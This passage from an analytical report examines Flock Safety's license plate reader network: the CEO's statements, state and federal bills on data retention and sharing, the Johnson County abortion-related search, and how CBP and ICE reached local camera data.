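That December, Langley reportedly emailed all of Flock's police customers to warn them of a "coordinated attack" by activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness". Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, released the email and rejected its premise. He replied that residents were asking him and their elected leaders questions, and that this was "democracy in action". The police chief in Charlottesville told a local news outlet that "communities get to have a say on how they want to be policed". Stanley praised both responses. The two chiefs defended local control better than Langley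 had, because they accepted that residents might use it to reject Flock.

Langley also told police that a 404 Media story about officers using Flock to track someone who had self-administered an abortion was "entirely false". 404 Media stands by the story and accuses him of lying.

Langley later apologized. "My comments were a mistake and I apologize," he told *Forbes* in an article published on July 17, 2026, adding that some groups had "real valid criticisms of the business". He now says maps of Flock's cameras are "perfectly fine" if nobody is committing a crime. Novak (2026), in *Flock's CEO Is Sorry for Calling Privacy Activists 'Terrorists'*, suspects the apology was public relations, and points out that the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson had mocked the "terroristic" remark two days earlier. The timing fits that suspicion, but Langley may have been both embarrassed and persuaded.

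In August, Flock's CEO apologized for police misuse of Flock. After listening to an interview with one woman, he said, "It kills me that she went through that", according to McGraw Hill's *Flock CEO Apologizes for Cases Where Surveillance Technology Abused* (2026). He also met with an automotive journalist whom police had wrongly stopped after Flock cameras tracked his car, as the journalist recounts in The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*. Later that month, he said the country has to prioritize "compromise" between privacy and safety. Malwarebytes' *Flock wants privacy to meet surveillance halfway* (2026) counters that the public has already been the one compromising.

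In late October, *Flock Safety CEO Caught on Leaked Audio* (Charles, 2026) reported on a recording in which Langley still dismissed the backlash as fake and blamed bots. Bots may well have amplified it, but people wrote to the police chief in Staunton and voted to end the contract in South Kingstown.

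## The case for stricter rules, and the law as it stands

Langley says that limits on police are simple for Flock to follow once a legislature enacts them. A third group wants legislatures to enact many more. Its members would let police keep plate readers but require them to delete most scans quickly, search only for listed purposes and share less with other agencies. A judge or an outside auditor would check that police comply.

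### Keeping the alerts without the archive

A plate reader can send an alert about a stolen car without keeping a record of every other car that passed. Alerts affect drivers whose plates are on a hotlist and a few others the system mistakes for them, while stored scans affect everyone on the road. Supporters of stricter rules therefore treat the two separately. The Policing Project's *Model Statute Authorizing and Regulating the Use of Automated License Plate Readers*, from a center at New York University's law school, defines "historical data" as scans stored for later access and defines hotlists separately. The Institute for Justice's model bill, which has a warrant rule for past locations, makes the same distinction.

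Support for some kind of rules extends beyond civil liberties lawyers. The White House drug policy office paid for the *Model Automatic License Plate Recognition System Act* (2026), a draft law by LAPPA, a nonprofit that writes model bills for states, though the draft doesn't represent the office's official position. Hawley wrote in his August op-ed that cameras can help find missing children and catch fleeing criminals, and that Congress should pass privacy protections that apply to every vendor. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, also thinks it's possible to balance privacy and security.

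The ACLU now prefers a ban, but it has written one of the most detailed versions of the compromise. Its *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), released in February for state legislatures, prohibits all government use of plate readers and then lists exceptions. Police could check passing plates against a hotlist to find cars that are stolen, connected to a felony or a missing person, or registered to someone with an outstanding felony warrant. They could also look for unregistered, uninsured and uninspected cars, as long as they didn't target a racial or income group beyond its share of the population. This last exception is arguably looser than Flock's own terms, in which customers agree not to use the data for traffic enforcement.

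Police would have to delete other scans after 48 hours. To keep some longer, an agency would have to make a sworn written request that names the cameras or the plate, gives the dates, and promises to seek a court order within seven days. The judge would need specific facts showing probable cause that the scans matter to a felony or missing person case. A defendant could make the same request, which could help someone whose car was across town at the time of a crime. If nobody applied to the court in time, or the judge refused, the agency would have to destroy the scans immediately.

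The sharing rules would hurt Flock's business more than the deletion deadline would. An agency could give specific scans to another in-state agency that agreed not to pass them on, but it could not give any outsider direct access to its system. Out-of-state police would need a warrant or another court order. National Lookup could not operate in a state with this law.

To enforce these rules, the model law would bar courts from using evidence that police gathered in violation of it, unless the evidence helped to clear a criminal defendant. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for actual damages or $1,000, plus legal costs. Audit logs would become public records with the plates blacked out, and each agency would publish a yearly report showing how many plates it scanned, how many matched each hotlist, and how many matches led to arrest and prosecution. Residents could use those reports to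 work out how many plates police scan for each prosecution, which they can't learn from Flock's count of crimes solved. In May the ACLU adapted the text for towns as the *Local Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026).

The Brown University case shows what police would give up. On December 13, the day of the shooting, they could have asked to preserve scans from cameras around Providence going back to December 11. They wouldn't have needed the plate, because the request can name cameras instead, and a judge would very likely have granted an order after two killings. One usable scan from those two days would have given them the plate. But they would have lost the record of the gunman's car since December 1, along with any scan they hadn't thought to preserve in time.

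California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has made the same objection to a much longer deadline. The California Legislature's *SB-274 Automated license plate recognition systems* (2025) cleared both houses in September 2025 and would have given police 60 days to delete most scans that matched no hotlist. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that police may not learn they need a scan until after the deadline, particularly in a cold case. Langley's story about the killer who drove to the Los Angeles airport illustrates his concern.

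Flock's own statistics weaken this objection for everyday police work. If about 90 percent of searches happen within a week of the scan, a short retention period would not affect most of them. But the remaining 10 percent may include some of the most serious cases, so a count of searches is not enough to determine how much a 48-hour limit would hinder investigations. A legislature would need to know how many cases police solved only because they had older scans.

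### Whether there are "few regulations"

The ACLU complains that there are few regulations. Several states, including populous ones, do have plate reader laws that bind the police whatever Flock's policies are. Senator Josh Hawley therefore overstated the problem when he went further than the ACLU and, in a letter to Flock, called the company's internal policies "in practice, the only safeguards for hundreds of millions of Americans" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, 2026).

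Most states still have little or no law on plate readers. Watford (2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of more than a dozen states with laws on police technologies, including drones and facial recognition as well as plate readers. The plate reader laws let police keep scans for anywhere from three minutes in New Hampshire to 30 months in Georgia.

The table compares five state laws, as legislatures passed them, with the ACLU's model. Maine's dates from 2009, California's and Minnesota's from 2015, and Virginia's from 2025.

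| Law | Retention period | Permitted uses | Sharing | Audits and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | Hotlist checks by police | No recording or transmission of ordinary scans | Quick deletion leaves almost nothing to audit |
| Maine | 21 days | Investigations and safety concerns based on specific facts | Data is confidential, for law enforcement use | Misuse is a crime |
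| Minnesota | 60 days | Active criminal investigations; a warrant to monitor a suspect, except in emergencies | Other police agencies, with a recorded reason | Independent audit every two years; willful misuse is a misdemeanor |
| California | No general limit for local police | Purposes listed in each agency's published policy | Public agencies within California | Periodic audits by the agency; people harmed can sue for at least $2,500 |
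| Virginia | 21 days | Criminal investigations, missing people, human trafficking, stolen vehicles and wanted people | Virginia agencies, with few exceptions | Agency audit every 30 days; willful misuse is a misdemeanor |
| ACLU model | 48 hours | Hotlist checks, tolls, parking and secured areas | Specific scans within the state; a court order for outsiders | Yearly public report; $1,000 in damages |

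Minnesota's law comes closest to the middle position overall, even though its retention period is 30 times as long as the ACLU model's. An outside auditor checks each department, and if the audits show a pattern of serious violations, the state can make the department switch off its readers. Virginia has a shorter retention period than Minnesota, but its departments audit their own searches.

Washington joined these states in March 2026. Its law, Senate Bill 6002, limits data retention to 21 days and restricts plate readers to felonies, gross misdemeanors, stolen vehicles, wanted people, and missing or endangered people. According to Ban the Cams' *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026), critics find the retention period too long and the permitted uses too broad. They have a point about the uses, since gross misdemeanors in Washington include shoplifting.

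Illinois and New Mexico have focused on how outsiders plan to use the data. A 2023 Illinois law forbids agencies to share scans for enforcing abortion restrictions or investigating people over their immigration status, and requires out-of-state police to promise in writing not to use them for those purposes. New Mexico's legislature passed a bill in February 2026 to stop sharing with agencies and companies that plan to use the data "in ways that violate New Mexico values", in the words of the ACLU of New Mexico's *Driver Privacy and Safety Act*. These rules protect the people a state most wants to protect without restricting ordinary police cooperation. But they depend on outsiders being honest about their plans, because nothing in a scan shows how an officer intends to use it.

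Warrant requirements have been harder to pass. Colorado's SB26-070 would have required a warrant for historical location data, but its two sponsors gave up on it for the year in April, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). Other bills would restrict police less, so a state can have a plate reader law and still let its police do almost everything they did before. A Kentucky proposal summarized by BillTrack50 would allow 90 days of retention. The Gazette (2026) reported on an Iowa bill that would give private operators 30 days to delete their scans and make a breach a misdemeanor. Two police associations backed an Arizona bill that EFF's director of investigations, Dave Maass, ranked among the weakest he had seen, according to Phoenix New Times.

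At least four states (California, Maryland, Minnesota and Virginia) require audits by statute. At least five (Georgia, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Virginia) make misuse of plate data a crime. Elsewhere, prosecutors have to rely on general laws against stalking or computer misuse. The description "few regulations" is fair for the country as a whole, but not for Minnesota or New Hampshire.

### Whether police obey the rules they have

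California offers the most evidence, and it is discouraging. The state's 2015 law lets public agencies share scans only with other public agencies, and the attorney general reads this to exclude federal and out-of-state police. In 2020 the state auditor examined four law enforcement agencies and found that none had a policy that included everything the law required. Los Angeles had no plate reader policy, and none of the four agencies had audited its users' searches.

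Three years later, EFF and two California ACLU affiliates wrote to 71 police agencies in the state that they said were illegally sharing scans with police outside it. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the city of El Cajon over out-of-state sharing in October 2025, almost ten years after the law took effect. El Cajon had told the state that it disagreed with Bonta's reading of the law, so the case is partly a dispute over what the law means. The failures the auditor found are harder to excuse, because the law plainly required agencies to publish a policy.

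In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois plate data, in violation of state law. The access came through one of the pilot projects that Langley had failed to disclose. Because the company itself gave the agency access, better training for local police would not have prevented it.

The ACLU can cite both states as proof that limits fail. Supporters of stricter rules can reply that California's law was weak because it set no retention limit for local police and gave nobody outside a department the job of checking its searches. Flock has since switched off National Lookup in California, which suggests that a sharing ban can work when the vendor builds it into the software. But that took years of pressure, and a rule that depends on software lasts only as long as the vendor maintains it. New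 Hampshire's rule is easier to enforce because police can't share scans that have been deleted.

### Hawley's investigation and the September hearing

Congress paid little attention to plate readers until 2026. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation on August 26 and gave Flock until September 8 to produce documents. In the op-ed, he said that he didn't know whether Flock had broken the law and that older statutes might already cover some of what it does. His office said he sent similar demands to Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon on September 3, with a deadline of September 16.

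Hawley then invited the chief executives of all four companies to testify on September 23 before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee he chairs. All four, including Langley, declined. Verkada told Roll Call that its chief executive couldn't attend but that the company was giving the subcommittee information. It added that it has no national network and that customers can see only the data in their own systems.

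The hearing was one-sided. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Always Watching* (2026) lists five witnesses: Marlow, Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice, cybersecurity engineer Benn Jordan, Arizona sheriff Ross Teeple, and Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver whom police wrongly arrested. Even the sheriff had ended his county's Flock contract. *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that Teeple had asked Flock about people clearly visible in its images. He said the company told him the resolution was too low to recognize anyone, even as he was looking at pictures in which he could recognize people.

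Senators from the two parties feared different uses of the same records. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether police could track women seeking abortions in states that restrict them. Hawley agreed that they might, and wondered how hard it would be to list everyone who attends gun shows. Marlow told them that abortion patients and gun owners "are part of the same community" when it comes to mass surveillance. These examples were hypothetical, but they help explain why conservatives and progressives both support stricter rules.

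Speakers at the hearing wanted different remedies. Jordan asked for independent security tests of surveillance vendors and a national privacy law like the European Union's. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, said she had seen the cameras both save people and enable abuse in her state. That week she and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, asked the Justice Department to pair federal funding for plate readers with proper oversight.

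### What the bills in Congress would do

The Constitution doesn't let Congress order state and local police to carry out a federal policy. But Congress can control federal agencies, regulate companies and attach conditions to federal money, and the bills use all three methods. The Washington Times (2026) reported on August 20 that no bill in Congress would ban the cameras outright.

The Perry–García amendment, which the ACLU supported in May, would attach a condition to federal highway funding. According to The Auto Wire (2026), its tolls-only rule would bind only the states, counties and cities that wanted the money. Its sponsors proposed it for a $580 billion transportation bill in the House. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and more than 40 other organizations urged the House transportation committee to adopt it, citing an FBI plan to spend $36 million on a nationwide plate reader system.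 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, has proposed a milder bill that would let states keep some transportation money only if they banned plate readers except for tolls, stolen vehicles and missing persons.

Four House Republicans have gone after federal agencies and federal funds:

- Tim Burchett's H.R. 9800, from July, would bar federal agencies from buying, operating or accessing plate readers, and state and local governments from spending federal money on them. Agencies that obtained data anyway would have to delete it within 30 days and could not use it in court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant*.
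- Thomas Massie's H.R. 10221, the Flock-Off Act, would cut off federal money for the cameras and for access to their data. Agencies would have 180 days to shut down systems that they run with such money. The bill exempts tolls and some cameras within a mile of a land border.
- Greg Steube's H.R. 10606, the FLAFO Act, would let federal agencies use networked plate readers only with a warrant. It makes exceptions for emergencies, missing people, and certain defense and security agencies.
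- Keith Self's proposal would restrict federal funding and require a warrant before federal agencies use data from state or local Flock cameras, except in emergencies.

None of these four would stop a town from paying for Flock with its own taxes. Police1's *Bipartisan 'Flock-Off Act' would block federal funding for ALPR systems* reports that Massie's bill targets federally funded cameras. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Flock-Off Act* (2026) also covers only devices that send images or data to a remote or cloud system. It would not cover a plate reader that checked plates inside a patrol car and transmitted nothing, so it leaves room for systems that alert police without creating an archive.

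Hawley introduced the Stop Flock Abuse Act on September 30. Zeff (2026), in *Josh Hawley bill would keep drivers' Flock data from being sold*, quotes him calling the system "a nightmare for individual liberties", but the bill would regulate plate readers without banning them. It would limit data retention to 10 days, require encryption, ban facial recognition on the cameras, and stop companies and local governments from selling or sharing the data with anyone outside government. It would also require officers to get written approval before a search and supervisors to carry out routine audits. Smalley (2026) describes these provisions in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*.

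Despite its name, the bill would change Flock's main product little. A department using Flock's recommended seven-day retention setting would already meet the 10-day limit. The sharing ban applies to recipients outside government, so police departments could keep searching one another's cameras through National Lookup. Written approval is also much weaker than a warrant if it comes from inside the department. The bill would help most against long retention and commercial sale, though commercial sale is a bigger issue at Motorola than at Flock.

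Two days later, Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Ban Flock Act. It would prohibit federal agencies from using plate readers and block federal funding for state and local governments that use them (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act*, 2026). Smalley adds that it would let people sue the federal government if plate readers violated their rights. The act wouldn't make local cameras illegal, but few cities could afford to give up federal money to keep them.

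The size of that threat could become a legal problem. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money for refusing to expand the program. If the Ban Flock Act puts all of a state's federal funding at risk, states would have a strong argument that it coerces them. The Perry–García amendment is safer because it concerns roads and highway money, though it would also threaten far more than 5 percent.

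None of these proposals had become law by November 10, when Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026) counted at least nine pending or expected in Congress and found no national rules in force. Smalley reported that it was unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for a vote after the November elections. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Marlow called it a "very good sign" that both parties were sponsoring bills, but he wants Congress to unite behind a ban.

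### Where the three positions part

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Flock and the police believe that old scans and distant cameras help solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. If police can solve most of those crimes with alerts and scans from the last two days, stricter rules would leave few more unsolved. If they can't, legislators have to weigh the unsolved crimes against everyone's privacy. The case for stricter rules also depends on how much the stored scans reveal about an ordinary driver, and how much more police can learn from them with AI.

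A second factual dispute is about enforcement. Flock trusts audit logs and local officials to catch abuse, while supporters of stricter rules trust statutes, judges and outside auditors. The ACLU doubts that any of these will work, and California's record gives that doubt some support.

The main legal question, which courts have not settled, is whether the Fourth Amendment requires police to get a warrant to search stored scans. If it does, the warrant that the Institute for Justice calls the "bare minimum" is a constitutional requirement that neither Congress nor a town could waive. Otherwise, legislators would have to create any warrant rule. Whether a town that owns its scans can keep outsiders from accessing them depends on contracts and state law.

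Better evidence on all these points would probably narrow the disagreement between Flock and the supporters of stricter rules. It would have less effect on the ACLU, which also objects on principle to recording innocent drivers.

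## Who can search a town's cameras

The ACLU warns on its campaign page that scans go into "a nationwide database". Responding to a similar claim, Flock Safety says "No such database exists" and adds that customers own all of their data. Both organizations are describing the same servers, but the ACLU is worried about who can search the scans, while Flock's answer concerns who owns them.

Most of Flock's police customers have agreed to let other departments search their scans, which matters more to a driver than who owns the scans or where the servers are. Legally, each of Flock's thousands of customers has a separate collection. Flock stores these collections in the United States with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, according to its published policy. Shared storage doesn't by itself expose anyone, just as Google keeps many millions of people's email on its servers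 without letting users read one another's messages.

### The settings, from no sharing to National Lookup

In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Langley explained that each police department has an administrator who chooses its sharing settings. The narrowest setting shares nothing, so only the department's own officers can search its scans. The administrator can also share with other departments one at a time, which Flock calls one-to-one sharing. Broader settings give access to every agency within a certain distance, such as 10 miles, or every agency in the state, and the broadest setting is National Lookup.

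To use National Lookup, a police department has to share its own scans. Langley wrote that the tool searches the cameras of other departments that "have also opted in to share", and *Sharing is Caring?*, published by Have I Been Flocked, a website that posts Flock audit logs, describes the national network as "generally said to be reciprocal". A police chief who wants to look for a stolen car in the next state therefore has to let every other participating department look for cars in his town. This probably helps explain why so many departments take part. The ACLU found that police sharing in Massachusetts gave 7,000 agencies and organizations across the country access to data about residents' movements.

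Once a department has joined National Lookup, officers elsewhere can search its network without asking permission. An officer enters a plate number and a reason, and the software checks every participating network at once. Langley says the officer needs the complete plate number and that a partial plate or a description is not enough. The Brown University investigators, who had only a description, therefore could not have started with National Lookup.

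That limit is the best argument against the ACLU's phrase "nationwide database", since an officer can't use National Lookup to find every red pickup truck in the country. But police who want to follow a particular person usually know the plate number or can easily look it up. With the full number, they can search the scans of three quarters of Flock's police customers as if they were one database. The ACLU's phrase is a fair description of what those officers can search, but not of who owns the scans, and it doesn't apply to a town that has kept its cameras to itself. "Network" is a better noun, and Hawley used it when he wrote to Langley about a "national surveillance network" (Fortune, 2026).

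A search appears in the audit log of every agency whose cameras it covered, so a reporter or resident can learn from one town's log what police in other states were looking for. One national search can leave thousands of entries, which inflates some of the figures drawn from these logs.

It is harder to establish whether sharing was ever the default. Flock Safety promises in *Controlled Access* that "Sharing never happens automatically." ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a specialist named Atstupenas, who says that broad sharing is the default on some platforms and that "consent on paper is not the same as a decision in fact". His comment about defaults referred to plate readers in general. Langley's concession that departments could too easily switch on National Lookup by mistake fits the point about consent better, since it suggests that many departments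 enabled the feature without understanding it.

Mountain View, California, may be an exception, because the city says Flock enabled nationwide searches without its permission. ABC7's *Mountain View suspends license plate readers* reports that the police chief turned off the cameras because he had lost confidence in Flock. The mayor, Emily Ann Ramos, asked why anyone had built in "this back door."

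Flock has since taken some choices away from its customers. In an email to the Palo Alto police, Flock Safety (2026) admitted that some California communities had shared scans with other states and that "clearer guidance and stronger safeguards" would have helped them obey the law. The company disabled National Lookup for California agencies in March 2025, but it didn't block new one-to-one sharing with out-of-state agencies until June. Since August 2026, customers everywhere have had further ways to limit outside searches of their networks, according to Axios' *Valley cities are suddenly very wary of Flock cameras* (2026).

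One-to-one sharing can also grow until it resembles the setting it replaces. Van Pelt argues in *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing* that one-to-one searches have increased as states have tightened their laws, and suspects that police are building a "shadow network" to evade those laws. The increase alone doesn't prove evasion, because departments will naturally set up more one-to-one links if their state bans National Lookup but lets them share with one another. To show evasion, van Pelt would need to find links that cross state lines where the law forbids it, or searches that a department ran for somebody else.

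*I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) describes a council member in Gig Harbor, Washington, who worried about that second possibility. Nearby Puyallup belonged to 593 networks, and the council member asked what would keep it from putting Gig Harbor's data "all over 593 networks". If the settings work as Langley describes them, Puyallup can give others access only to its own cameras. But a Puyallup officer could still search Gig Harbor's scans on behalf of a colleague in another department and pass on the result.

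### The Johnson County search

In May 2025 an officer in the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, used National Lookup to search for the car of a local woman who had self-administered an abortion. The officer entered "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason. The search reportedly covered 6,809 Flock networks and more than 83,000 cameras, according to a letter to Flock from two House Democrats, Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025). That is more than two thirds of the 120,000 cameras Flock claimed more than a year later. The number of networks exceeds Flock's count of police customers, probably because neighborhood associations and businesses also let police search their cameras.

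The sheriff, Adam King, denied that his deputies had been investigating an abortion. He said the woman's family had called for help because she had run away after the abortion and they feared she was hurt, and that deputies searched as widely as the system allowed to find her quickly. Flock Safety repeated his account in June 2025, writing that deputies were looking for a missing person and that Johnson County never had her under criminal investigation or charged her. Flock also said it had audited all the searches in its system and found "not a single credible case" of police using it to locate vulnerable women seeking healthcare.

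A detective in Johnson County gave a different account in a sworn affidavit, saying deputies opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus" after a report from the woman's alleged romantic partner. They logged evidence of the abortion and consulted prosecutors about possibly charging her. The investigation stayed open for weeks, during which detectives interviewed her and reviewed her text messages about the abortion.

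Parts of both accounts can be true, because deputies can worry about a woman's health and investigate her at the same time. But Flock's statement that she was never under criminal investigation is very hard to reconcile with deputies asking prosecutors about charges. The affidavit is also better evidence, because the detective swore to it, while the sheriff and Flock were responding to bad publicity. Flock's audit doesn't settle the matter, because the company evidently counted this search as a missing person case, which is the interpretation in dispute.

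Langley argued in August 2026 that police couldn't have been investigating the woman for having an abortion, because that is legal in Texas. Stanley describes self-administered abortion as illegal there. Texas bans nearly all abortions but exempts the pregnant woman from punishment, so prosecutors would have had little basis for charging her under the bans. That doesn't show why the deputies ran the search, and they still asked about charging her.

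Flock says she turned up safe in Dallas a couple of days later, but it doesn't say that a camera led police to her. A statewide search would have covered Dallas, though the deputies couldn't have known in advance that she was still in Texas.

No one outside Johnson County had to approve the search, whatever the officers' motive. It included cameras belonging to Mount Prospect, Illinois, even though Illinois bans using scans to enforce abortion restrictions. In January 2024, Flock had added to its software the promise that Illinois requires from outside agencies, but the decision was still up to the officer who wanted the data. In June 2025, Flock began automatically excluding Illinois cameras from searches whose stated reason contained certain terms. This filter works only if officers give their real reason.

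### Access that towns did not expect

Garcia and Krishnamoorthi report that Mount Prospect's police department opted in to National Lookup without learning that other participants could then search its scans, even if they had no data-sharing agreement with it. The department said nobody had explained the consequences. Because a setting in Flock's software controls access, towns that count only their written agreements with other police departments can badly underestimate how many agencies can search their scans.

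In August 2026, Pflugerville, Texas, a city of about 68,000 people near Austin, learned that its police had shared data with more than 400 agencies, only 83 of which had formal data-sharing agreements with the department, according to KEDT (2026). Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies* reports that a resident's public records request revealed the number. Those agencies searched Pflugerville's data 1.6 million times in six months, while the city's own police searched it 5,078 times.

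The ratio of more than 300 outside searches for each local one is probably less sinister than it looks. If officers in hundreds of departments run wide searches, each search appears in Pflugerville's log, even though the officers may never have heard of the city. Most of those searches would have found no scan there. The 1.6 million figure therefore counts how often outside searches included the city's cameras, and is a poor measure of how often police learned anything about its drivers. It is still evidence of a very open network, because any of those searches could have returned a Pflugerville driver's movements.

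Other cities' totals need the same caution. Stanley reports that police around the country searched data from Syracuse, New York, 4.4 million times. A class-action lawsuit alleges that out-of-state agencies searched San Francisco's data more than 1.6 million times in seven months, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. Adding these figures together could count the same search more than once, because a national search can appear in the logs of every participating city.

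Pflugerville officials blamed Flock, saying that an issue in the cameras' operating system had let in agencies that weren't the city's partners, FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas* reports. The police chief, Willie Richards, praised plate readers as an investigative tool but said that his department must have confidence that its safeguards and settings "function exactly as intended". Alternatively, an administrator could have switched on a broad sharing setting that admitted hundreds of agencies without signed agreements. In that case, the ACLU's statement that only 83 agencies "had authorization" would describe the city's agreements but not the access its software settings allowed.

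A record of who changed Pflugerville's settings, and when, would show whether an administrator chose broad sharing or the software ignored the city's choice. Better training or a clearer screen might have prevented an administrator's error, but a software fault could expose even towns that choose their settings carefully. KEDT reports that police in nearby Round Rock decide which agencies Flock approves but don't have written agreements with all of them, and that the number of agencies is far larger than in Pflugerville. Round Rock's chief, Allen Banks, said he had limited which employees could enter data and had no plans to stop using the cameras unless the city council told him to.

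Markovich (2026), in *Arizona law enforcement quietly tapped Flock’s national database through no-cost deals*, found that at least eight Arizona agencies had made more than 110,000 searches over four years without buying cameras or holding paid contracts with Flock. They had free deals instead, which the company and the agencies made largely out of public view. Some police departments said that their own reviews had found no misuse, and these figures do not contradict them.

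The free deals let police search Flock's network without paying, which the ACLU's description of access for agencies "with a Flock contract" leaves out. Agencies without cameras also had no Flock scans to share, so the common description of access as an exchange doesn't fit them. A town that joined National Lookup to trade scans with other towns was, in effect, also supplying departments that gave it nothing. Because these agencies got access for free, their city councils had no purchase to debate.

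### Customs and Border Protection and the federal pilots

Others besides local police have searched town cameras. An early sign came from Loveland, Colorado, where, Marlow and Stanley write, police chief Tim Doran raised concerns that federal agents were using the town's plate data. Flock told him that federal agencies no longer had access to Loveland's plate readers. Langley denied at the time that Flock had any federal contracts.

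Langley corrected the record in a Flock Safety statement on August 25, 2025, acknowledging pilot projects with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI). He had paused them the week before because of confusion and concern about the purpose of the investigations, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* (2025).

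Flock still maintained that it had no contract with any agency of the Department of Homeland Security, because it treats a pilot as a step before a contract. Its later post, *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?*, explains that it used to offer prospective customers a pilot before they signed. Marlow and Stanley call the pilots contracts. The distinction would not have mattered to Doran, who was concerned about whether federal agents could see his town's data.

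During a limited pilot, CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 Flock cameras, according to police records from three departments described in 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One of the departments said it hadn't known or understood that it was sharing data with CBP. The 80,000 figure counts the cameras CBP could reach in its searches, not the drivers it found or its searches about immigration. It is close to the number of cameras in the Johnson County search, which suggests that a federal agency in a pilot could search about as widely as a sheriff's office in National Lookup. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), which oversees the police in Berkeley, California, says CBP reached cameras in Illinois through National Lookup.

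*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, describes three ways immigration agents could get at local scans in Washington state. It draws on audit logs and other documents obtained through public records requests. At least eight police agencies deliberately opened the "front door" by sharing their networks one-to-one with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also appears to have searched the networks of at least ten other departments through a "back door", without their explicit authorization. In a "side door" search, a local officer runs the search for a federal immigration agency.

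Front-door access is a local choice, so a town's residents can hold their own police chief responsible for it. Back-door access is much harder to reconcile with Flock's principle that customers decide who sees their data. The Washington researchers found that discrepancies between Flock's audits and other documents made it impossible for outsiders to determine the full extent of access.

When Flock paused the pilots, it put federal agencies in a separate user category so that a local administrator would know when a request came from a federal agency. It also promised that "federal users will not be added to Statewide or Nationwide lookup". If the software enforces this rule, a federal agency can now search a town's cameras directly only if the town agrees to one-to-one sharing.

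An agreement with one federal agency can still lead to searches that a town did not intend. Police in Richmond, Virginia, shared plate data with the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which investigates gun crimes. Stanley recounts that in June 2025 they found out the bureau had been making immigration-related searches without telling the city. Richmond then ended the sharing, and because the setting was one-to-one, it could do so without affecting other agencies, but the searches had already taken place.

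### Local officers who search for immigration agents

An ICE agent can get search results without a federal account by giving a plate number to a local officer, who runs the search and passes on the result. Because the search comes from a local police account, the rule that keeps federal users out of National Lookup doesn't block it. The log will show ICE's involvement only if the officer mentions it in the reason for the search.

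In 2025, 404 Media obtained search data showing that ICE had indirectly accessed Flock's system thousands of times through local police. AZCIR (2025), an investigative newsroom in Arizona, found searches in the data by Arizona agencies, with terms such as "ICE ASSIST". The anonymous anti-Flock timeline *Documented Misuse* puts 404 Media's count at more than 4,000 searches. The count covers searches by local officers across many networks and relies on the reasons they typed, so it misses searches made to help ICE under a vaguer reason, such as "investigation". It may also include searches unrelated to immigration, since ICE investigates drug and trafficking crimes too.

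Citing audit logs released through a public records request, the ACLU reports that police searched Denver's data more than 1,400 times for ICE from June 2024 onward. That count covers searches of Denver's cameras by any department, so some may also be in 404 Media's total. Evanston, Illinois, found at least seven ICE searches of its data, despite a state law against sharing it with ICE, and its police then revoked out-of-state access. These counts can't be used to work out how many immigrants ICE found or arrested with the help of the cameras, because the logs don't record what happened after each search.

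State agencies with no obvious link to immigration can also run searches for ICE. 404 Media reports that the police of the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission regularly did so, and that thousands of agencies were sharing their cameras with them, according to records as of the end of January 2026. In Washington state, the university researchers found only limited cases of local agencies searching on behalf of federal immigration authorities, but numerous similar searches by agencies elsewhere that had access to Washington's networks.

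Flock replies that ICE has no direct access to its cameras, systems or data. In *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?*, it writes that there is "no hidden back-door access in Flock technology" and that it cannot override a local agency's decision not to work with ICE. Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel told ABC15 that the company had no contracts "with ICE or any sub-agency of the Department of Homeland Security". An EFF attorney told the same station that ICE doesn't need a contract if local police run searches on its behalf.

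Flock's reply may well be accurate about user accounts in 2026. It is less accurate about the past, because one of the paused pilots involved HSI, which is part of ICE. Marlow and Stanley call the reply misleading because, they argue, people were worried about ICE having any access, direct or indirect, and Flock knew its customers were providing it. On a podcast, Langley has since accepted the point about indirect access, but said that Flock "can't make that our problem as a company".

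His better defense is that police often work with federal agents on serious crimes. He listed several examples in his June 2025 statement. Police in Taylor, Michigan, and HSI used Flock's plate readers in an investigation of online child sex trafficking that led to seven arrests. The FBI's Denver office and local police used them to find the suspects in a $12 million jewelry robbery. A complete ban on searches for federal agencies would make such cases harder.

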